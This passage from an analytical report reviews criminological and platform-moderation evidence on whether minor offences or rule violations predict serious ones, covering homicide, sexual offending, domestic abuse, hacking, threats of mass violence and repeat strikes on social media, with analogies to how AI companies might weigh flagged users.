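In Liu's thesis, which used the same method, the largest group contained 88% of offenders, whose crimes stayed at a fairly stable level of seriousness. Another 6.4% had a high estimated average of 7.6 points at age 10, which then fell sharply. The remaining 5.6% had more varied records with more grave crimes. For the two small groups, the number of earlier convictions did little to predict how serious the next would be, although an effect is harder to detect in a small group.

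Such groups depend on the chosen model. Francis and Liu cite an earlier comparison of four related models, in which the models produced similar groups from the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development data but substantially different ones from Philadelphia data. Researchers also form the groups from whole careers, so the path that determines a person's group is not yet known at their first conviction.

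### Men who went on to homicide or serious sexual assault

Researchers can start with people who committed a serious crime, rather than follow offenders over time, and compare their records with those of other offenders. Keith Soothill and colleagues did this for the British Home Office in *Murder and Serious Sexual Assault* (2002). They studied 386 men convicted of murder and 678 convicted of serious sexual assault on women between 1995 and 1997, all with earlier convictions for other crimes. They compared each man with offenders of similar age from the same police area who had a similar number of previous convictions.

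Earlier convictions for wounding, robbery, arson and kidnapping were more common among both the murderers and the sexual offenders than among their comparison groups. Convictions for some less violent crimes were also more common, including theft from automated machines among the murderers and stealing from a dwelling among the sexual offenders.

Howard, Craik and colleagues (2023) repeated and enlarged this study for the UK Ministry of Justice in *Escalation in the severity of offending behaviour*. They started with the roughly 245,000 people in prison or on probation in England and Wales on 30 June 2021, and selected adult men who had at least one earlier sanction (a caution or conviction) and whose current conviction was no more than ten years old. They excluded women because too few had committed the most serious crimes for a reliable analysis.

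Among the selected men, 3,746 had escalated to nonsexual homicide and 234 to sexual homicide, meaning a killing with a sexual element or motive. Homicide included murder, attempted murder and manslaughter, but not deaths caused by driving. Another 5,316 men had escalated to serious sexual assault, chiefly rape, attempted rape and assault by penetration. Of these, 1,264 had a record of less serious sexual offences and 4,052 had no record of sexual offences.

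Howard and colleagues compared these men (the cases) with men from the same prison and probation population who had not escalated (the controls). They matched all of them on age. For both kinds of homicide, and for sexual assault by men without a sexual record, they also matched on the number or pace of earlier sanctions, including violent ones. For men with a sexual record, they instead used an official score for the risk of further in-person sexual offences. They found matches for 3,731 of the nonsexual homicide cases, with an average of 17 controls per case. They then weighted the controls so that both groups had the same total weight.

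The next table gives some of their results for nonsexual homicide. The odds ratio compares the odds of escalation for men who had a given earlier offence with those of similar men who didn't, so a figure above 1 means the offence was a sign of higher risk.

| Earlier offence | Men who escalated | Weighted controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wounding with intent | 419 | 220 | 1.66 |
| Handling stolen goods | 932 | 760 | 1.33 |
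| Theft, other than of or from vehicles | 1,935 | 1,736 | 1.26 |
| Robbery | 879 | 638 | 1.22 |
| Wounding without intent | 268 | 207 | 1.20 |
| Drug possession or supply | 1,840 | 1,973 | 0.88 |
| Drink driving | 661 | 939 | 0.82 |
| Less serious violence | 1,932 | 2,109 | 0.77 |
| Harassment | 942 | 1,126 | 0.73 |

(Howard and colleagues write that they put each man in only one of the broad categories, such as theft or less serious violence. But the percentages for those categories add up to far more than 100, so the counts probably cover each man's whole record.)

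Wounding with intent to cause grievous bodily harm was the strongest common sign of escalation to nonsexual homicide. Of the men who escalated, 11.2% had a conviction for it, compared with 5.9% of their controls, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 before further adjustment. A warning system based on this offence would still have missed almost nine in ten of the men who escalated.

Harassment and violence below the level of "actual bodily harm" were much more common in both groups, but appeared less often in the records of men who escalated than in those of their controls. Among nonviolent offences, theft and handling stolen goods were associated with a somewhat higher risk of escalation, and drink driving and drug offences with a lower one. The seriousness of an earlier offence was therefore a poor guide to whether it was associated with a higher or lower risk.

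The contrasts were sharper for sexual homicide, but the numbers were small. Wounding with intent appeared in the records of 33 cases and 11 weighted controls, and an earlier serious sexual assault appeared in those of 16 cases and 4 controls. Harassment was again less common among those who escalated, with 31 cases and 54 controls.

The earlier offences that signalled serious sexual assault differed depending on whether the man already had a sexual record. Among men who did, sexual assault of a child was the most important sign, found in 363 cases and 219 weighted controls. Indecent exposure, a less serious sexual offence, was less common among cases (51) than weighted controls (109). Among men with no sexual record, child neglect, arson, threats to kill and wounding with intent were all more common in those who escalated.

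The oddest result was for welfare fraud. It appeared in the records of 101 men with no recorded sexual offences who went on to commit serious sexual assault, but in those of only 33 of their weighted controls. Howard and colleagues had not expected this and could not explain it. They tested dozens of earlier offences for associations with several outcomes, and warn that some associations, especially those based on small numbers, could be due to chance.

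These results partly support both sides of the dispute. The type of earlier offence helped to predict the later one, although it should have added little if all offending came from one trait and the matching captured how much of that trait each man had. Serious violence was associated with later homicide, and sexual offences that involved more coercion or younger victims were associated with later serious sexual assault. Howard and colleagues interpret this as lasting specialisation. But for nonsexual homicide, most of the odds ratios were fairly close to 1, and many killers had mixed records of theft, violence and driving offences, as the versatility view would predict.

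### Who and what the comparison leaves out

Everyone in the comparison already had a criminal record, because Howard and colleagues excluded 1,905 men whose first recorded offence was a nonsexual homicide and 3,167 whose first was a serious sexual assault. Based on their figures, about 19% of the men under sentence for nonsexual homicide and 30% of those under sentence for serious sexual assault had no earlier sanction, compared with about 14% of men under sentence for other crimes. No system based on earlier convictions could have identified these first-time offenders.

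The men in this population who escalated to homicide or serious sexual assault did not have longer records either. Before matching, those who escalated to nonsexual homicide had an average of 10.0 earlier sanctions, against 12.6 for the eligible men who had not escalated. For serious sexual assault by men without a sexual record, the averages were 6.9 and 12.5. Age may explain part of the gap for homicide, since the killers were about four years younger on average at their previous offence, but it cannot explain the gap for sexual assault, where the men who escalated were slightly older.

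But the population is unusual. People who offend often are more likely to be in prison or on probation on any given day, which raises the average for the men who had not escalated. In the general population, where most people have no convictions, a criminal record would probably be a much better sign of risk. Similarly, an AI company would see a weaker link between minor and serious misuse if it compared its most dangerous accounts with other flagged accounts instead of with all accounts.

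The matching also changes what a result below 1 means. Harassment counted as a violent offence, so a man with a harassment conviction was matched with controls who had a similar amount of violence on their records, often assaults. The odds ratio of 0.73 means that harassment was a weaker sign of future homicide than other violent offences, not that it makes homicide less likely. Howard and colleagues explain that a man with one harassment sanction and one other violent sanction may be more dangerous than a man with only the other sanction, but less dangerous than a man with two violent sanctions for offences other than harassment.

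Conviction records also leave out many crimes. Most sexual and domestic abuse never leads to a formal sanction, so some men who seem to have started with a serious crime may have already committed many lesser ones that nobody reported or proved. Some of the controls may also have committed serious crimes without getting caught.

Changes in the law and in policing also distort the comparison. Courts now convict more people of breaching restraining orders, which forbid contact with a victim. Controls with recent convictions had more chance to get such a record than killers who had been in prison for years. Across the whole period, a breach appeared in the records of 122 men who escalated to nonsexual homicide and 288 weighted controls, an odds ratio of 0.50. When Howard and colleagues looked only at killers convicted in the last two years, the ratio rose to 0.74, and for men who killed a female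 partner, it rose above 1. A company that introduced a new classifier last month would have a similar problem, because the classifier could not have flagged accounts the company had already banned.

The study starts from men who had already killed, so it cannot show how likely a man with a particular record is to kill. It also leaves out men who committed a wounding and then stopped offending, because they were no longer in prison or on probation in June 2021. Howard and colleagues say that following offenders forward in time would reduce this bias, but they expected such a study to include perhaps only dozens of men who went on to commit each of the most serious crimes.

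### Following offenders forward to homicide

Soothill, Francis and Liu (2008), in *Does serious offending lead to homicide?*, examined later homicide convictions among people already convicted of a grave offence in England and Wales between 1979 and 2001. The offences were arson (45,915 people), blackmail (5,774), kidnapping (7,291) and threats to kill (9,816). All four groups were more likely than the general population to be later convicted of homicide.

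Liu's thesis puts kidnappers' risk of a homicide conviction at about 1 in 100 over twenty years, roughly double the risk for the other three groups. Convictions for more than one of the four offences also doubled the risk. Even after these serious offences, then, homicide convictions were rare. The probability for shoplifters must be much lower, since they are far more numerous and homicides are few.

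## Evidence on particular pathways to serious offences

Studies of whole criminal careers group burglars, drunk drivers and killers together, so they could miss a strong link between one offence and a more serious one. Researchers have looked for such links in four areas that resemble what AI companies watch for: sexual images of children, partner abuse, computer crime, and talk of mass violence.

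### From images of children to contact abuse

Possessing sexual images of children is a serious crime, not a low-severity signal, but it is relevant here because many people fear that this mostly online offence leads to sexual offences involving physical contact with a victim (contact offences). This fear is a version of the gateway hypothesis, that committing a lesser offence makes a person more likely to commit a worse one. It has some basis, because sexual interest in children is one of the best predictors of sexual offences against them, and it is more common among image offenders than among men who have committed only contact offences.

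Seto, Hanson and Babchishin (2011), in *Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses*, tested the idea with two meta-analyses. The first covered earlier contact offences. In 21 samples with 4,464 online offenders, mostly men caught with images, 12% had such an offence on official record. In six studies that asked the men directly, 55% of 523 admitted to one. The second covered reoffending. Of 2,630 men followed for between 1.5 and 6 years, 4.6% committed a new sexual offence of some kind. In the studies that gave the type of offence, 2.0% of the men committed a contact offence and 3.4% a new image offence.

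The 12% and the 55% come from different groups of men, and the second group is much smaller, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of how much abuse the police missed, though it suggests they missed a lot. But both figures describe what men had done before they were caught, and a man who had already abused a child did not escalate because of the images the police later found. An image offence may therefore be a better sign of existing abuse than of future abuse. Once British police have identified suspects, they use a tool called KIRAT-2 to help decide which image cases to investigate first, based on how likely each suspect is to have already committed a contact offence.

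A much larger meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of recidivism rates among individuals who commit child sexual exploitation* (Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues, 2025), pooled 30 samples with 25,978 people, almost all of them men. It separated those with only image offences from those who also had a contact offence. The table shows reoffending in official records after about five years.

| Sexual offences on record | New contact offence | New image offence | Any new sexual offence |
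|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.6% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| Images and contact | 8.8% | 8.8% | 22.2% |

A contact offence on a man's record, rather than the images, predicted another contact offence. Baskurt and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the gateway hypothesis.

One of their samples comes from *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending*, a study for the UK Ministry of Justice by Emeagi, Sullivan and colleagues (2024). The sample included 3,827 men under sentence in England and Wales in June 2018 whose only sexual convictions were for indecent images of children. According to the ministry's appendix to the study, 140 of them (3.7%) had a proven new image offence over the next two years, and 5 (0.13%) had a proven direct contact offence. Another 23 (0.6%) committed an indirect contact offence, such as inciting a child to sexual activity without taking part in it.

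*Specialization In and Within Sexual Offending in England and Wales* (Howard, Barnett and Mann, 2014) found the same pattern in the records of 14,804 sexual offenders. Image offenders were the most specialised group, and men with noncontact offences very rarely crossed over to other types of sexual offence. Where crossover did occur, it tended to involve men who had abused children in person and were later convicted of image offences, the reverse of the order people fear.

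Official records clearly leave out most of these men's new image offences. In studies that asked offenders directly, 38.3% reported a new image offence, about nine times the official rate. For contact offences, Baskurt and colleagues found only two studies with self-reports. In one, 3.8% of 132 men reported a new contact offence, and in the other, none of six men did. Baskurt and colleagues describe these rates as similar to the official ones, but the 3.8% had accumulated in about two and a half years, while the official figure for all image offenders was 1.5% in nearly five. With so few men, chance could explain the difference, and the men had volunteered for treatment, so they may not be typical.

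Police who supervise these men also report more reoffending than researchers do. In *Examining the sexual offending patterns of registered sexual offenders in Greater Manchester*, Flynn, Hill and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of 188 people whom the police had recorded as committing an image offence between 2013 and 2022. Police later recorded another offence for 89 of them (47%), and for most of those 89 it was sexual. In about a quarter of the original cases, the police had not brought charges because of insufficient evidence, so the sample includes suspects whom studies of convicted men would miss. The figures are strong evidence that many image offenders continue to offend, but they combine image and contact offences, so they do not show how many people moved from one to the other.

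Viewing images could also be a gateway to contact offending even if few image offenders go on to it. If 0.1% of men with no sexual convictions committed a contact offence over five years, the recorded rate of 0.6% among image offenders would be six times as high. Baskurt and colleagues had no such comparison group. All the men in these follow-up studies had also been caught, and arrest, treatment or supervision may have stopped some from going further. The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that image offenders usually progress to contact abuse, but it leaves open whether viewing images adds to a man's risk.

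### From domestic abuse to killing

The sociologist Mildred Pagelow wrote in 1981 that almost all researchers agreed that "batterings escalate in frequency and intensity". Many police forces have since worked on that assumption. In *How does domestic violence escalate over time?*, Boxall and Lawler (2021) report that officers give more weight to signs of escalation than to other factors when judging whether an abuser will reoffend, even when no checklist prompts them to.

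Bland and Ariel (2015), in *Targeting Escalation in Reported Domestic Abuse*, tested the assumption on 36,000 police records from Suffolk, England, covering 2009 to 2014. They scored each incident with the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which counts the days in prison that sentencing guidelines recommend as a starting point for a first-time offender. An offender's record does not affect the score, so harsher sentences for repeat offenders do not distort it.

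Bland and Ariel found that 76% of victim-offender pairs never appeared in a second call. Among the 727 pairs with five or more calls, the calls tended to come closer together over time, but there was no statistically significant rise in severity. Less than 2% of pairs accounted for 80% of all the harm, and in over half of these cases, the police had no earlier record of domestic abuse.

Average harm in the Suffolk data did rise over the first ten calls, but Barnham, Barnes and Sherman (2017) explain in *Targeting Escalation of Intimate Partner Violence* that this happened because the pairs with more than three calls had high levels of harm. By the later calls, most of the milder pairs had dropped out of the average. An AI company that plotted the average severity of users' first, second and third violations could see the same rise even if no user's violations became more severe.

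Barnham and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale in the Thames Valley, west of London. They followed 52,296 people for two years after their first recorded incident of abusing a partner. The police recorded no further crime against a partner for 77.6% of them, and only 1.7% had later crimes that added up to more than ten days of recommended prison time. 3% of the abusers caused 90% of the harm. Among the few people with many incidents, the incidents became more frequent but, again, not more serious.

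They also followed the 100 most harmful abusers of 2010 over the next few years. The harm caused by this group fell sharply in 2011 but remained high, and was very low on average from 2012 to 2015. Some decline was to be expected, because people selected for an exceptionally bad year are likely to have a less extreme one next. Some of the worst offenders may also have been in prison.

Boxall and Lawler reviewed the research and found that escalation is the exception in studies that count incidents of partner abuse, but most women who are asked whether the abuse is getting more frequent say that it is. In one study of women who had come into contact with the police, 57% said so about the previous year. Unreported violence can explain only part of the difference, because studies that ask victims to list individual incidents also find little escalation. Boxall and Lawler suggest that the lists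 miss coercive control, a pattern of intimidation and rules that governs a partner's daily life and often has no separate incidents to count. They also suggest that the same behaviour may do more damage the longer it lasts, so a victim can be right that the abuse is getting worse even when the number of assaults is stable.

A sequence of domestic violence calls reflects what the police did as well as what the abuser did. *Deterrence or Backlash?* (Amaral, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) examined 124,000 emergency calls in the West Midlands and found that an arrest cut domestic violence calls by 51% over the following year.

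The main rival account starts from women who were killed. Monckton-Smith (2020), in *Intimate Partner Femicide*, took all 575 killings of women by men listed in a British database for 2012 to 2015, and identified 372 in which the killer was a partner or former partner. From news reports and official reviews, Monckton-Smith arranged the recurring themes in order, then refined the sequence with 25 cases known in more detail from professional work. It has eight stages:

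1. The man has a history of abuse, control or stalking before the relationship.
2. The relationship becomes serious unusually fast.
3. He controls his partner's daily life, with or without violence.
4. Something threatens that control, most often a separation.
5. He tries to regain it, and the threats, stalking or violence increase.
6. He starts to see killing as a solution.
7. He plans it.
8. He kills her.

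The man had controlled his partner in all 25 detailed cases, and his past included control, domestic abuse or stalking wherever information about it existed. But Monckton-Smith studied only relationships that ended in a killing, with no comparison group, so the study can't show how many men reach the third or fifth stage and never kill anyone. The study also found control at every stage, but Monckton-Smith set out to read the cases in terms of coercive control, which made that finding more likely.

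Monckton-Smith does not claim the sequence is inevitable. The third stage can last a lifetime, and far more relationships reach a breakdown of control than end in homicide. In a later report for the Home Office, Monckton Smith (2022) describes the stages as points of increasing risk, each with a chance to stop the progression. This is a more modest claim than a forecast, but to test it, researchers would still have to follow couples forward from each stage and count how many reach the next.

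The two bodies of research conflict less than they seem to. Bland and Ariel measured the severity of recorded crimes, whereas many of the signs in Monckton-Smith's sequence, such as a sudden separation or a search for a new partner's address, would score zero on a harm index. Monckton-Smith also observed that the violence of the killing was not directly related to that earlier in the relationship. If so, a rising harm score would be a poor warning of homicide, and it would make sense that so many of the worst cases in Suffolk had no earlier call to the police.

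Strangulation does stand out as a predictor of murder or attempted murder by a partner. Boxall and Lawler report that in police data, 7% to 10% of domestic violence victims had survived being strangled by their partner. Among women whose partners killed them or tried to, the share was 43% to 45%. The two figures come from different studies, but together they imply a likelihood ratio of roughly 4 to 6. A meta-analysis of 17 studies found that the odds of a man murdering his partner were seven times higher if he had strangled her before.

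Even so, most men who have strangled a partner will not kill her. In Australia, about one woman a week is killed by a current or former partner, while one in four women report abuse by a partner in their lifetime. A sevenfold increase in such a low base rate still leaves a low probability, though strangulation is serious enough in itself to justify urgent action.

### From game cheats to hacking

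*Pathways into Cyber Crime* (2017), an influential report by the UK's National Crime Agency, describes how young people become hackers. It draws on interviews with offenders and with people on the edges of offending. Some had started on websites that offer cheats for video games, or on forums about "modding" (altering a game's software). They then moved to criminal hacking forums, where they found cheap tools that required little skill. The challenge and the respect of other members often mattered more to them than money. The average age of suspects in the agency's cybercrime investigations in 2015 was 17, compared with 37 in its drug cases.

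The account plausibly describes how some offenders learned their skills. Like Monckton-Smith's sequence, however, it is based on people who had already committed serious offences. Cheating in games is common among teenagers, and interviews with hackers cannot show how many teenagers who cheat never go on to hack.

*Characterizing Eve* (Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues, 2018) analysed more than a decade of posts on one of the largest underground forums. It describes the vast majority of users of such forums as involved in minor deviance at most, and only a small number as involved in serious crime. To see whether that small number stood out, the study compared the forum activity and contacts of members already known to be of interest to the police with those of other members. Some features of a member's activity helped to predict who would be of interest to the police.

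This supports part of the NCA's account, because it suggests that what people do on a forum is informative even when merely being there is not. But the study has some of the same problems that any study of AI accounts would have. A skilled criminal who avoided attention would count as harmless, and a member who stopped posting may have moved to a private channel to do something worse.

If most young hackers began with game cheats, a cheat forum may be a sensible place to advertise legal alternatives or explain the law, but this pattern would be a poor reason to treat an individual cheater as a future criminal. The same applies to a teenager who asks a chatbot to help alter a game. If the teenager later asked about other people's passwords, those requests would be evidence of a risk even without the earlier one about the game.

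### From talk of an attack to the attack

Mass attacks are much rarer than the other crimes in this section, but attackers often reveal their plans. The best-known evidence comes from the *Safe School Initiative* (2002), in which the US Secret Service and the Department of Education studied 37 attacks on American schools by 41 current or former students between 1974 and 2000. Before 81% of the attacks, at least one other person, usually a friend, classmate or sibling, knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning it. Only 17% of the attackers had threatened the target directly.

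The FBI found less leakage among adults. In *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States Between 2000 and 2013*, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) examined 63 people who had tried to kill others in a populated place. They found evidence that 56% had revealed an intent to commit violence to someone other than the target, including 51% of the adults and 88% of the attackers under 18, of whom there were only eight.

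Both studies also depend on hindsight because they start from known attackers. Investigators question people who knew the attacker, and a classmate may remember a remark that would have seemed unimportant if no attack had followed.

Even when a sign is this common among attackers, very few of the people who show it may go on to attack. Suppose that 80% of school attackers reveal their plans, and that 1% of other students write something similar in a year without meaning it. The likelihood ratio is 80, far higher than that of any violence-risk tool discussed earlier. But if 1 student in a million carries out an attack in a year, only about 1 in 12,500 students who write such things will do so. All these numbers are invented, and studies of attackers cannot supply a real figure for the 1% because it describes other students.

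Threat assessment grew partly out of Secret Service research on 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent Americans since 1949. In *Assassination in the United States* (1999), Fein and Vossekuil reported that fewer than a tenth of them had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. They therefore distinguished between making a threat and posing one. Some of the most dangerous people never make threats, and many people who do are not dangerous.

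In a school, a threat assessment team usually includes an administrator, a psychologist or counsellor, and a police officer. The team treats a threatening message as a reason to find out more, rather than trying to calculate the chance that the student will attack. It asks what the student meant, whether there is a grievance against a particular person, whether the student can get a weapon, and whether anyone has seen signs of a plan. Each answer adds new evidence from a different source, which can overcome a low base rate. If the student was joking or has calmed down, an apology or a conversation may be enough. If the intent seems to persist, the team may warn the target, have the family lock away its guns, arrange treatment or involve the police.

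Virginia has required its public schools to use threat assessment teams since 2013, so researchers can study threats instead of attackers. Cornell, Maeng and colleagues collected 1,865 cases from 785 schools for *Student Threat Assessment as a Standard School Safety Practice* (2018). The odds that a team would classify a threat as serious were about four times as high if the student had a weapon. The odds that a student would then try to carry out the threat were about 12 times as high for threats classified as serious as for the rest (confidence interval about 5 to 30).

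So the inquiry does seem to separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones. However, most of the threats concerned fights and other violence much less serious than a massacre, so the results provide little evidence on whether teams can identify a future mass killer. The teams' accuracy may also look worse than it was, as with the risk tools used on offenders, because they may have prevented some of the attacks they thought likely.

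An AI company can read what a user wrote, often in more detail than a classmate would hear, but it can't interview the user's teachers or check whether there is a gun in the house. It needs someone outside the company to complete this kind of inquiry.

### What makes a precursor informative

The stronger precursors in these studies tend to have high specificity, but they miss many cases. Strangulation predicts the killing of a partner better than an earlier call to the police does, and in the study by Howard and colleagues, serious violence predicted later homicide better than lesser violence did. However, more than half of the women whose partners killed or tried to kill them had no known history of strangulation.

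It also matters whether the earlier and later offences involve the same type of harm, and the evidence for this is unusually clear. Emeagi and colleagues concluded that earlier offences of the same kind may best explain a particular type of sexual reoffending. The Ministry of Justice's appendix gives the share of men with different records who committed a new image or indirect contact offence within two years.

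| Earlier convictions | New image or indirect contact offence |
|---|---|
| Two or more for images or indirect contact | 10.3% |
| One for images or indirect contact | 3.3% |
| Two or more for direct contact with a child | 0.9% |
| One for direct contact with a child | 0.6% |
| Other sexual offences | 0.3% |
| No sexual offences | 0.06% |

Men with two convictions for direct contact offences against children were less than a third as likely to commit the kind of offence in the table as men with one image conviction, even though their earlier offences were more serious. The rate tripled with a second conviction for images or indirect contact. Supervision may explain some of this, because the police probably examine known image offenders' computers more often than other men's.

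However, the table is evidence only of persistence. It supports the prediction that a man convicted of image offences will commit more of them, but provides no evidence on whether he will do something worse. The domestic abuse studies are also evidence only of persistence. Their repeat offenders came to police attention for abuse more and more often, but the abuse did not become more serious.

The evidence that risk falls over time is mixed. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Reoffending among child sexual offenders* reports that 7% of 1,092 men in New South Wales committed another sexual offence within ten years of their first police proceedings for a child sexual offence, and that the risk was highest in the first two years. In the English data, the probability of a new direct contact offence also fell with time spent in the community without offending. For a man with a typical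 medium risk score, the modelled probability over two years was 0.96% at the start and 0.15% after five years without an offence. But the estimate was so uncertain that the true fall could have been anything from about 20% to 97%, and the Ministry preferred earlier research, which suggested that the risk halves. For image and indirect contact offences, the Ministry found no evidence that the risk fell with time. An old flag may therefore lose predictive value for some kinds of misuse but not others, so these data do not support deleting all flags after the same period.

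Signs of preparation have the strongest rationale as warning signs, although the measurements supporting them are the weakest. In the FBI study, 77% of the attackers spent at least a week planning, and 46% spent at least a week on preparations such as getting weapons. Monckton-Smith found internet searches for ways to kill, purchases of weapons, surveillance of the victim and attempts to get her alone. In one case police described, officers arrested a man for stalking his wife after they separated and found that the boot of his car contained everything he would need to abduct and kill her.

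Such acts take effort, and few people have an innocent reason to do several of them together, so the likelihood ratio should be high. These studies didn't measure it, because they didn't count how often people who never attack anyone do the same things. A single act is much easier to explain innocently than a combination, since crime novelists look up ways to kill and hunters buy guns. Preparation may also leave little time to respond. In Monckton-Smith's cases, planning lasted over a year in one instance but perhaps only a couple of hours in others.

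## What strike records on social platforms show about repeat violations

Social media and gaming companies have kept strike records for years. These records resemble an AI company's more closely than police files do, because they cover whole accounts, mostly start with minor acts, and include many people who will never commit a crime. Several companies have published how often penalised users break the rules again. They usually report that this is uncommon, and they tend to credit their warnings.

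### The published figures

Monika Bickert, Meta's head of content policy, reported in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (February 2023) that "nearly 80%" of users with few strikes did not violate the rules again in the next 60 days. Meta used to impose long penalties quickly, such as a 30-day block on posting. It now typically restricts accounts from the seventh violation, after a series of warnings and explanations. Bickert argued that the long blocks had frustrated well-meaning people, made patterns of violation harder to spot, and sometimes let bad actors stay on the platform longer.

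In 2019, YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* reported that 98% of users never broke the rules, and that 94% of those who received a first strike never got a second. YouTube then began to give a warning before the first strike. In 2023, its *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* reported that more than 80% of creators who received a warning never violated its policies again. Both times, YouTube could count only violations that had already happened, and it didn't state how long it had followed anyone.

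Xbox (2023) reported that fewer than 1% of players received a temporary suspension in 2022 and that a third of those players received a second. It then introduced a strike system, and Xbox (2024) reported that 88% of players with a strike had received no further penalty since the system launched. Some of those players had had months to reoffend after their strike, and others perhaps only days.

TikTok's head of product policy, Julie de Bailliencourt, reported in *Supporting creators with an updated account enforcement system* (2023) that almost 90% of repeat violators kept breaking rules through the same feature, such as comments or live video, and that over 75% kept breaking rules in the same category. These figures cover only repeat violators, so they don't show how many violators repeat.

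People who work on moderation have a similar impression. One participant interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said many violators break a rule once and stop after some education. Another agreed that most are not repeat offenders, and warned platforms against assuming that everyone who breaks a rule is malicious.

These figures count any further violation or penalty, so they don't show whether a user's misuse became more serious. A user who goes from spam to a death threat counts the same as one who posts more spam. Meta, YouTube and TikTok can also remove an account after a single severe violation, so a person whose first recorded violation was severe may never appear among the users with a few strikes.

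### A group that rarely repeats can still be risky

A strike can help predict violations even if 80% of users with one don't violate again, depending on how often other users violate. Suppose a platform has a million users, 10,000 of whom have a strike. Over the next 60 days, 20% of users with a strike violate again, roughly as in Meta's figure, and 1% of the others commit a first violation.

| | Users | Violate within 60 days | Rate |
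|---|---|---|---|
| With a strike | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Without a strike | 990,000 | 9,900 | 1% |

Users with a strike are 20 times as likely as users without one to commit a violation in a 60-day period, although four in five of them do not. Users without a strike still account for 83% of violators in that period because there are so many more of them.

Meta didn't publish a rate for users without strikes, but YouTube and Xbox published something close to one. On YouTube, about 2% of users ever broke the rules, while 6% of those with a first strike got a second, three times the rate. On Xbox, fewer than 1% of all players were suspended, while a third of those suspended were suspended again, more than 33 times the rate. Both ratios are crude because they don't account for how active each user was.

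Users with a strike may be much more likely to commit violations in general without being more likely to commit serious ones. Suppose that 200 of the million users commit a serious violation within the 60 days. If 2 of the 200 had a strike, the rate is 1 in 5,000 for users with and without strikes, so a strike doesn't help predict serious violations. If 40 of them had a strike, users with a strike were about 25 times as likely to commit a serious violation. Meta's figure would be 80% in both cases.

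### How long and how well anyone looked

A study of X, formerly Twitter, shows how much a repeat rate depends on the length of follow-up. X lets volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and displays a note once raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) traced 10,799 accounts that had at least one post corrected this way between October 2022 and June 2024. Of the accounts with long enough follow-up, 5.4% had another post corrected in the first 4 days, 13.8% by day 28, 20.2% by day 60, 25.0% by day 90 and 35.5% by day 180.

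Almost 95% of accounts had not repeated a violation after four days, but this fell to about 80% after 60 days, which happens to match Meta's figure, and to under 65% after 180 days. Counting repeats over a short period can therefore overstate how many users have stopped breaking the rules.

Many violations also go unrecorded. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) trained a classifier to recognise personal attacks and ran it on 2.2 million comments posted on English Wikipedia's discussion pages in 2015. After allowing for false alarms, they estimated that only 17.9% of attacks led to a warning or a block within a week. If each attack independently had that chance of a penalty, a user who made three more attacks would have a 55% chance of receiving no further penalty.

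An account's first recorded violation may follow several unrecorded ones. Chuai and colleagues also looked for notes that volunteers had proposed but X hadn't displayed because too few raters agreed on them. About a quarter of the accounts with enough history had at least two other posts with such notes in the 180 days before their first correction. A language model rated posts with undisplayed notes almost as misleading, on average, as the corrected ones.

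Some people stop breaking the rules because they leave the platform. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) found that Wikipedia editors were much more likely to leave if administrators had blocked them, especially in their first months. An editor who has left can't be blocked again, so counting repeat blocks would make the departure look like reform. Similarly, a user who took a refused question to another company's chatbot would look reformed in the first company's records.

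Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, tried to separate the two. They collected 11.8 million removal notices that Reddit moderators had addressed to 9.3 million users between 2021 and 2025, and found that moderators did not act against most of these users again. They then estimated how likely each user was to have withdrawn (posting far less than before), resisted (continuing to break rules at an unusually high rate) or complied. For resistance, they used

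later removals ÷ (later posts + later removals)

which puts a user with three removals in a handful of posts far above one with three in several hundred. A plain strike count treats those two users alike.

The "compliance" category, however, covers everyone who neither withdrew nor resisted, including people who were never likely to break a rule again and so had nothing to change.

### Did the warning change anyone?

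Bickert took Meta's 80% as a sign that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. YouTube wrote of its 94% that the system "works". They may be right, but the figures would fit equally well if most violators would not have broken the rules again even without being told about the first violation. Researchers would need to compare these users with similar users who broke the same rules and were not told.

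YouTube's figures show how easily a comparison without such a group can mislead. Before YouTube introduced warnings, 6% of users with a first strike got a second. Afterwards, up to 20% of warned creators violated again. These rates aren't comparable, because the first counts second strikes and the second counts any violation after a warning, and YouTube's rules and detection had changed in between. They therefore don't show that warnings tripled the repeat rate. The company's more flattering conclusion also lacks a comparison group.

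Many people who receive a first strike may not have meant to break a rule. Meta now lets users erase a first, non-severe strike by completing a short exercise on the rule they broke. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that over 2.1 million Facebook users did this between January and April 2025. In an attached survey, nearly half of the Facebook respondents said that they hadn't known the rule, and over 35% said that Meta had misunderstood their post. People who have just received a strike have a motive to say so, but Bickert had already conceded that Meta misunderstands some posts, such as a joke about being on the way to "kidnap" a friend for dinner. If even half of these answers were honest, a large share of first strikes carried almost no information about intent.

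Chuai and colleagues used a comparison group, matching corrected posts with similar posts whose proposed notes X never displayed. They tracked the accounts behind both sets of posts for four weeks before and after. Among accounts with no earlier correction, displaying a note changed the number of new posts by −0.1%, with a confidence interval from −2.7% to +2.6%. The number of posts that a language model classed as misleading rose by 3.8% over the first four days, which was not statistically significant. A repeat rate like Meta's can therefore arise even when a correction has no detectable effect on the corrected account.

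The result has limits. A note on X carries no penalty, whereas a strike on Facebook moves the account closer to one, and the data exclude accounts that X had suspended before the data were collected. The average may also hide differences between accounts. The quarter of accounts that had posted misleading content most often before a correction published 10.2% more posts afterward. They also seemed to publish 8.3% more misleading posts, but that increase was no longer statistically significant after Chuai and colleagues adjusted for multiple comparisons.

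Random assignment would answer the question better, and some platforms have tried it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor.

### Predicting a ban from the first ten posts

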